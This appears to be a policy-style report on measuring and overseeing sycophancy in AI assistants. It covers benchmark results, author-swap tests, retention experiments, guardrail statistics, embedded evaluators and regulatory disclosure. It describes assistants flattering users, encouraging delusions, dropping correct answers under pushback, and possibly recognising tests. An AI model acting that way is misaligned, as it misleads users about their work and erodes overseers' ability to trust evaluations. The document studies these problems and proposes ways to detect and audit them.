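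Suppose the grader catches 80 percent of excessive replies and wrongly flags 8 percent of acceptable ones. If 10 percent of replies are truly excessive, it flags 15.2 percent of all replies. If the true share rises to 15 percent, it flags 18.8 percent. But it would also flag 18.8 percent if the true share stayed at 10 percent and a change in the assistant's style, such as more exclamation marks, raised the false alarm rate from 8 to 12 percent. The company therefore couldn't tell from the increase alone whether its assistant had become more flattering.

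To distinguish these cases, people should check a random sample of both flagged and unflagged replies from every release, without knowing which release each came from. In *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, Batzner, Stocker and colleagues criticise earlier research for not evaluating how people perceive the replies.

Newer graders agree fairly well with human judges. Bhattacharjee and colleagues' grader matched the majority of three judges on 275 of 299 replies, or about 92 percent, but its errors could still hide a change of two or three percentage points. Yu and Rau found that AI graders reproduced the order of the study's five levels but were calibrated differently from people. Such a grader may be good enough to compare two releases but poor at enforcing a fixed limit, such as excessive praise in no more than 5 percent of replies.

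A general instruction to look for flattery works less well. Vennemeyer and colleagues measured how often each method scored an excessive reply above an acceptable one. Guessing would do so half the time. GPT-5.4, given the whole conversation, did so 70 percent of the time. Adding up all the praise in a reply raised the rate to 85 percent, and subtracting the praise the situation warranted raised it to 92 percent. The last figure fell to 84 percent when measured against the two teachers' judgments.

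The subtraction matters because an assistant can praise people more for good reasons. If users' essays improve, the number of compliments will rise even if every compliment is accurate. Using the same essays in every test prevents this, but the assistant's memory of its user complicates the author-swap test. An assistant that knows its user is a beginner may reasonably encourage her more than a stranger it knows nothing about. The tester should therefore give the stranger the same age and experience, so that the two cases differ only in whose work it is.

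Counting deserved praise as flattery would also push developers towards a colder assistant. In Naveed and Fain's study, people found the objective version less respectful. A company that adopted it to improve a faulty score would annoy its users without any benefit. One safeguard is to count both deserved praise that the assistant leaves out and undeserved praise that it adds.

### What public benchmarks measure

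Outsiders can already run several standard public tests, or benchmarks, most of which measure agreement with the user. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) describes SycEval, which includes a count of how often a model abandons a correct answer for a wrong one after the user objects. Another benchmark, ELEPHANT, covers gentler behaviour: comforting the user, softening criticism, accepting the user's description of a situation, and telling both sides of a quarrel that they did nothing wrong.

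SpiralBench tests for sycophancy and encouragement of delusions in 20-turn conversations where a second AI model plays the user. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) used an adapted version to compare models in the ChatGPT app with the same models outside it. SycoDrift, by Bhattacharjee and colleagues, contains 3,298 messages from invented users, and each message invites sycophantic agreement. SyPr, by Vennemeyer and colleagues, measures excess praise.

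| Benchmark | What it measures | Recent result |
|---|---|---|
| ELEPHANT | Four kinds of leniency towards the user | 57% to 82% of replies in four chat apps (Klem and Peters) |
| SyPr | Praise beyond what the situation warrants | 12.0% of replies for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 15.1% for GPT-5.4, 32.3% for DeepSeek V4 Flash (Vennemeyer and colleagues) |
| SycoDrift | Agreement where correction is due | Up by 7 percentage points, across 14 models, with a profile of the user (Bhattacharjee and colleagues) |
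| SpiralBench, adapted | Strength of sycophancy, up to 3 | 1.66 for GPT-4o and 0.78 for GPT-5 in ChatGPT (Klem and Peters, citing *LLM Spirals of Delusion*) |

The percentages aren't comparable across rows because each benchmark counts something different. Klem and Peters note that Gemini was the most sycophantic model on SycEval and the least sycophantic on ELEPHANT.

Results also depend on how testers reach the model. Researchers mostly use the API, a connection that lets software send requests directly, whereas the public uses an app with the company's own instructions added. Klem and Peters sent the same prompts both ways. ChatGPT's overall rate on ELEPHANT was 63.6 percent through the API and 81.6 percent in the app, and Claude's was 45.4 and 63.8 percent. By contrast, DeepSeek sided with both parties to a quarrel less often in the app (43 percent) than through the API (82.3 percent).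 A company could therefore publish a reassuring API score while its app got worse.

The mix of questions matters at least as much. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave excessive praise in 41.9 percent of replies about moral reasoning but only 1.3 percent of those about economics, so a benchmark with more economics questions would make the same model look more restrained. Wording also has an effect. Adding "What do you think?" to a message roughly doubled GPT-5.4's rate of excessive praise, from 7.1 to 15.2 percent.

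None of these benchmarks tests recaps, portraits or unrequested remarks in an account with months of real history. SycoDrift comes closest, because some of its messages concern users' beliefs about themselves and it can add a profile of the user. Its results also support testing with memory on, since a model with no history would have looked less sycophantic.

### Whether payment would settle it

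People tend to think more carefully about money than about clicking a thumbs-up. In *What is Generative AI Worth?*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026) surveyed American users of AI tools in July 2025 and March 2026. They offered each person a single random amount between $1 and $500 to give up all such tools for a month, then used the answers to estimate how much pay people would want for doing so.

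The average rose from $98 to $124.50. The median, the amount at which half of users would accept, rose from about $3 to about $11. (The paper gives the 2025 median as $3.39 in one place and $2.27 in another.) The average is much higher than the median because a minority would want much more money. About 12 percent refused even $500, and if each of them counts as exactly $500, they contribute around $60 of the $124.50.

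The offers were hypothetical, so people could overstate their attachment without losing anything. The amounts also cover everything the tools do, so they don't show how much people value compliments. In the survey, people who used AI for self-expression, which included chatting and reflection, were about 4 percentage points less likely to accept an offer than otherwise similar users. The figure was 6 points for technical help and 7 for finding information, so there is no sign that people value personal conversation most.

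*Artificial Aesthetics* (Karim, 2026) tested whether people would pay more for AI writing they found more attractive. In total, 117 people rated answers from four unnamed models, then bid up to $15 for access to the model they had chosen. Bids were only 52 cents higher for each extra point of rated aesthetic quality on a seven-point scale, a difference that chance could easily explain (p = 0.428).

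The result is less conclusive than it sounds. The 95 percent interval runs from about 76 cents lower to $1.79 higher per point, and the average bid was $6.70, so a sizeable effect is still possible. Karim explained the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak procedure to participants but never carried out the purchases, which removed the reason to bid carefully. The experiment also tested attractive prose, which isn't the same as flattery. It mainly suggests that a company shouldn't assume a higher rating means a more valuable product.

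A company would learn more from payment if people bid real money for a frank version and a flattering version of the same assistant, then bid again after learning how their work had fared. Some people might still knowingly pay for compliments, as they do for a flattering photograph. Their bids would show that they valued the flattering version, but the company would need to test its accuracy separately.

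### A decision about one feature

Suppose a company tests a memory-based feature called Insights, which adds short observations about the user to some replies. With Insights, 41.2 percent of users return within seven days, compared with 40.0 percent without it. In an author-swap test, the old version scores work 0.4 points out of ten higher when the user says it is theirs, and the version with Insights scores it 0.7 points higher.

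The first question is whether the tests were large enough to detect such changes. At 80 percent power and 5 percent significance, the return rates require

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.400 × 0.600 + 0.412 × 0.588) / 0.012² ≈ 26,000 users per group.

If the gap varies from item to item with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the author-swap test requires

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 1.5² / 0.3² ≈ 390 items per version.

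Each item needs two assessments, one for each supposed author, so the whole test takes about 1,570 assessments. Using the same items for both versions could reduce the number of items needed. If items that produce a large gap in one version tend to do so in the other, with a correlation of 0.5, about 200 items are enough.

At these sample sizes, the 95 percent intervals are roughly 0.4 to 2.0 percentage points for the rise in returns and 0.1 to 0.5 points for the growth in the gap, so chance is an unlikely explanation for either result.

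The gain means 12,000 more returning users for every million. Before counting this as an improvement, the company should check whether Insights sends a weekly notification. One expert at the workshop that Sigerson and colleagues describe warned that a team can raise a seven-day measure by sending a notification every seven days, without improving the product in the long run.

A guardrail for flattery needs a limit that the company sets before it sees the results. Suppose the limit is a growth of 0.2 points in the gap. A weak rule would block a feature only if the test showed a statistically significant increase. That would reward small tests, because with 50 items per version, a true increase of 0.3 points would escape detection about five times in six. A stronger rule requires the whole 95 percent interval to lie below 0.2. To have an 80 percent chance of passing a feature that adds no flattery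 at all, the company would then need

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 1.5² / 0.2² ≈ 880 items per version.

The company should also measure growth against a fixed reference version rather than the previous release. Otherwise, ten releases that each add 0.1 points could all pass and together add a full point, much like the gradual rise in the selection model.

Companies don't normally base a release decision on one metric. Sigerson and colleagues report that experiments are one of several inputs. A guardrail is useful because it stops a team from arguing that a large enough rise in return visits makes up for the flattery. That argument would be especially weak here, since people may be returning for the flattery.

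Insights fails the stronger rule, and even the best estimate of the growth, 0.3 points, is over the limit. The company should not release it in this form, but could test a version that uses the same memories and makes only neutral observations, such as "You usually bake on Sundays". If that version keeps most of the gain in returns and passes the guardrail, the company can release it.

A further rise in retention shouldn't change the decision about the original version, but marks from independent raters could. Suppose the old version gave the same items an average of 6.6 when they were presented as the user's own work and 6.2 when they were presented as a stranger's, and Insights gives them 6.9 and 6.2. If raters who don't know who wrote the items give them an average of 6.2, Insights overrates users' work by 0.7 points and the decision stands.

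If the raters give them 6.9, the old version was too harsh on everyone, and Insights now marks users' work accurately. If the marks are accurate for both weak and strong work, the company should then make an exception and release it, and also correct the assistant's harshness towards strangers.

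## What outside oversight can see and require

If the company released Insights anyway, outsiders could discover that its assistant had become more flattering, but not that the company had known. One person with an account could run the 1,570 assessments in the author-swap test. Outsiders couldn't run the retention test, which requires about 52,000 users of a product that only the company can change, and the result stays in the company's files unless the company publishes it.

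### What anyone can test

An outside tester can send the same prompts to each new release, count the remarks about the user and repeat the author-swap test. It helps to start early and save every reply, because companies withdraw old models and testers can't get new replies from them afterward.

Testing the app is harder, because the company may be running an A/B test on the tester. Two accounts can then get different versions of the assistant on the same day. A tester with enough accounts could make use of this. If a company gives a more flattering version to a random 5 percent of accounts, the chance that at least one of 20 accounts gets it is

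1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%,

and with 60 accounts it is about 95 percent. The tester might then spot the flattering version, but wouldn't learn whether it brought people back.

Test accounts also lack real history. Users can download their ChatGPT conversations, so researchers could ask several hundred people to donate theirs, then count the unrequested remarks month by month. But the counts may also change because people's lives do. A man whose marriage ends in June will probably hear more about himself in July, even from an assistant that hasn't changed. Sending the assistant a fixed set of prompts over the same months would help to separate changes in the assistant from changes in users' lives.

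In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, gives three reasons why testing a finished model isn't enough. Some of the worst risks may arise while a company is using a model internally, long before release. Models may also recognise a test, and many risks depend on a company's procedures as much as on the model. Apollo Research was mainly concerned with losing control of AI, but procedures also mattered in the GPT-4o update. Anyone could see that the model was gushing, but the public learned about the A/B test and the testers' doubts only because OpenAI chose to publish an account.

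### Which records would settle each premise

| Premise | Record that would settle it | Who could get it |
|---|---|---|
| People value information about themselves for its own sake | Real-money choices between a report on oneself and an equally entertaining report on somebody else | Any university with a modest budget |
| People use an assistant more if it tells them about themselves | Retention over several months, with the feature and in a random group without it | The company, or a regulator that orders it to hand over the results |
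| Users prefer flattery and return for it | Choices between frank and flattering versions, and retention under each | Researchers for the choices; the company or a regulator for retention |
| Training and product decisions favour whatever raises use | Reward weights, release rules and the written reasons for past decisions | The company, a regulator, or an evaluator whose agreement covers these records |

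An outsider can't settle the last premise from A/B results without the written reasons. Suppose two companies both find that a feature raises the user return rate by 1.2 percentage points and widens the author-swap gap by 0.3 points, but one drops the feature and the other releases it. Their test results are identical, so an outsider can't tell from them what each company decided or why.

Abandoned features matter for the same reason. If a company has quietly dropped five popular features because they flattered people, its released products will make it look less careful than it is.

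### What companies report about sycophancy

A system card is a company's published report on its tests of a new model. In its August 2025 card for GPT-5, OpenAI reported that the main GPT-5 model scored 0.052 on its own sycophancy test, where lower is better, and GPT-4o scored 0.145. OpenAI also sampled real ChatGPT replies and found that sycophancy had fallen by 69 percent for free users and 75 percent for paying users.

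The figures from real replies are more valuable to outsiders, who can't draw a random sample of other people's conversations. But OpenAI gave no retention figures with them, so readers can't tell whether any users left because the model was less sycophantic. If some did, and OpenAI released the model anyway, that would be good evidence against the fourth premise.

OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, published on 3 December 2026, lists the company's current methods as fixed tests, monitoring of training and internal use, simulated deployment and adversarial audits. These methods examine how a model behaves, but not how OpenAI weighs that behaviour against usage when it decides what to release.

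### Evaluators inside the companies

Embedded evaluators work inside a company and see information it doesn't publish. In *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had started giving "employee-like access" to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. The team's six members have access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions in certain categories, and it decides what information falls into those categories.

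Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in September that embedded evaluators should check whether a company keeps to its safety practices and promises, report any incidents, and help judge whether its models and training methods are aligned (quoted in Gyges, 2026, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*). His description doesn't mention product metrics. If a company publicly promised that no release would flatter people more than the last one, checking that promise would fit this role. Without such a promise, the evaluators have little reason to ask for retention data.

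OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with four organisations. Apollo Research will look for signs that models try to subvert human control, METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, Goodfire will study what happens inside the models, and Transluce will review OpenAI's alignment tests. OpenAI says the first assessments focus on models "during training and internal use" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*). This scope leaves out ChatGPT's retention figures and the goals of the teams that build its features.

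Two of the four could still come across relevant evidence. Transluce will check how well OpenAI's tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking, and flattery that keeps people talking might count as manipulation. METR will be able to sample records from the training run, where a habit of praising whoever gives the rewards might show up. Neither could tell from this evidence whether praise keeps people using ChatGPT.

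The agreements also limit what the evaluators can see and say. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the organisation's six weeks of access as "not comparable" to an employee's. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, but it will report what it asked for and whether OpenAI agreed. Reporting these requests could be especially useful for product metrics. When a company redacts a retention figure, the evaluator can tell readers that something is missing, but readers won't know the figure exists if the evaluator never asks for it.

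Release decisions are also harder to audit than models, because managers' reasons often exist only in messages and memories. The safety researcher Sydney Von Arx points out in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no evaluator at OpenAI can read the company's internal Slack. Apollo Research can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it some other way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal. OpenAI told NPR that embedded evaluations have no standards yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with evaluators.

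A company could redact most of what an evaluator does find. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) was about how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers. A company could give the same reason for hiding a test that showed how to raise retention, since the result would help competitors too.

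OpenAI's earlier contracts made a similar distinction. According to excerpts in OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), outside assessors had to keep information about the company's business, products and customers confidential. Under one excerpt, researchers could publish results from versions already open to the public. Under those terms, a researcher could publish an author-swap test of ChatGPT but would need OpenAI's written approval to publish the company's A/B results.

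Gyges argues that METR can't be a meaningful check on Anthropic because METR has social ties to AI companies' staff, it has too few people, and Anthropic can revoke any authority it has. These are good reasons not to treat evaluators as regulators, but weaker reasons to ignore their findings, since METR did tell readers that Anthropic had removed evidence. The more immediate problem with engagement data is that nobody has asked the evaluators to look at it.

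### What regulators can demand

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can order companies to answer questions, and it has asked several about engagement. It announced its inquiry into companion chatbots on 11 September 2025, according to Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz's *FTC Launches Inquiry Into AI Chatbots Acting as Companions*. The orders went to Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and X.AI.

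The FTC's *Order to File a Special Report* gave companies 45 days to reply, and the first subject it lists is how they "monetize user engagement." The FTC also asked how they design and approve chatbot characters, and it requested detailed information on user engagement and internal governance, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2025). These questions come closer to addressing the fourth premise than anything in the evaluators' agreements.

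The inquiry has limits. The FTC is particularly interested in children and teenagers, and it used its power to conduct broad studies that have no specific law enforcement purpose. The orders concern AI companions, so a company might argue that a year-end recap is a different product. Such studies can also be slow. The FTC sent similar orders to social media and video companies in December 2020 and published its staff report in September 2024. An AI company would replace its models many times over a period that long.

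In December 2025, dozens of state attorneys general wrote to 13 AI companies, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, about "sycophantic and delusional outputs". They asked the companies to allow outside audits and to let the auditors publish without the company's approval. That would give auditors more freedom than METR has at Anthropic or Transluce has at OpenAI. The letter doesn't oblige the companies to agree, but attorneys general can investigate under consumer protection laws and demand documents.

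California's law on companion chatbots, SB 243, took effect in January 2026. It requires operators to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, and to remind users they know are minors every three hours to take a break. From July 2027, operators must report each year on how they handle such crises. An earlier draft would also have restricted unpredictable rewards and other features that encourage excessive use, but legislators removed that part, so the annual reports will contain little about engagement.

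Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned AI systems that use purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that distort people's behaviour, impair their ability to make an informed decision, and cause or are likely to cause significant harm. The ban might cover an assistant that flattered someone into putting their savings into a hopeless business, but it almost certainly wouldn't cover one that called a user a "Creative Debugger" to get her to open the app again, even if it did the same to a hundred million people.

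### Whether companies should have to disclose engagement experiments

Much of the missing evidence may already be in companies' databases, so a disclosure law would often require them to share research rather than do more of it. The case for such a law is that if publication is voluntary, the public will see a selection of the evidence that favors the companies. A company that finds flattery doesn't raise retention has good reason to publish the result, while one that finds it does can earn more by keeping the feature and saying nothing.

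OpenAI asks outside assessors to examine "safety claims", which are specific statements about a model that can be tested with evidence and that include their conditions and limits, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). A law could take the same approach. For example, a company could claim that, with memory on, a release's author-swap gap is no more than 0.2 points wider than the reference version's. The company would submit its results with the claim, and an assessor could rerun the test.

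Companies would object that their experiments are trade secrets, and some are. If a company learns that a Sunday evening summary raises retention by two points, its competitors can copy the idea for nothing. The law could give the regulator the full results and the public only the effects on flattery and retention, without a description of the feature. It could also delay publication. In one of OpenAI's contract excerpts, confidentiality ended after two years for everything except trade secrets. But companies have good reason to interpret "trade secret" broadly, so the regulator should decide what qualifies.

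Flattery is also hard to define in law. Even the two experienced teachers in the study by Vennemeyer and colleagues often disagreed about which praise was excessive, and a court would do no better. This is a serious objection to banning flattery, but a disclosure law can instead specify a procedure for submitting set items under both authors' names and reporting the difference. The assessor would need to keep some of the items secret.

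Disclosure could also penalise warmth that people want. A user who chooses an encouraging personality hasn't been cheated, yet a public ranking from least to most praise would put the coldest assistant first. Companies could report too little praise as well as too much, and could report default settings separately from personalities that users choose. This would reduce the problem but not remove it, since newspapers would probably still print the simplest ranking.

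A disclosure law that applies only to experiments could also leave everyone knowing less, because a company could avoid it by releasing a feature to all its users without testing it first. The duty should apply to releases instead. Any change that reaches more than, say, a million people would need a flattery score, whether or not the company had run an A/B test. A company would then gain no legal advantage by skipping the test, and it would lose its best way of finding out which features people use.

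A company could still cut its tests short to avoid embarrassing long-run results. For the largest assistants, the law might have to require companies to keep a holdout group for several months, which would be a heavier burden than disclosure.

Embedded evaluators could check the results, particularly if the law protected their access. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic plans to propose ways for governments to support these evaluators by 15 December 2026, including their funding, access and independence. They would need different skills for this work, though, because someone who is good at catching a deceptive model may know little about retention statistics.

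### What an auditor should request

An auditor should choose which experiments to examine, rather than let the company choose. Suppose a company has run 40 experiments on personal features, and ten of them made the assistant more flattering. The company could easily pick ten harmless ones to show. If the auditor draws ten at random, the chance of missing all the flattering ones is only

(30/40) × (29/39) × … × (21/31) ≈ 3.5%.

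This works only if the list is complete, so the auditor should begin with that:

- a register of every experiment on memory, tone, recaps and portraits in the past two years, including abandoned ones
- for each experiment in the sample, the original plan, the flattery scores and the retention of everyone who started
- results from long-run comparison groups, including people who turned memory off
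- the reward signals in preference training, their weights and the dates when these changed
- the release rules, the written reasons for each decision and every case in which managers overrode a guardrail
- the targets and bonuses of the teams that build self-focused features
- access to the current and reference versions, with memory on, to run author-swap tests on the auditor's own items
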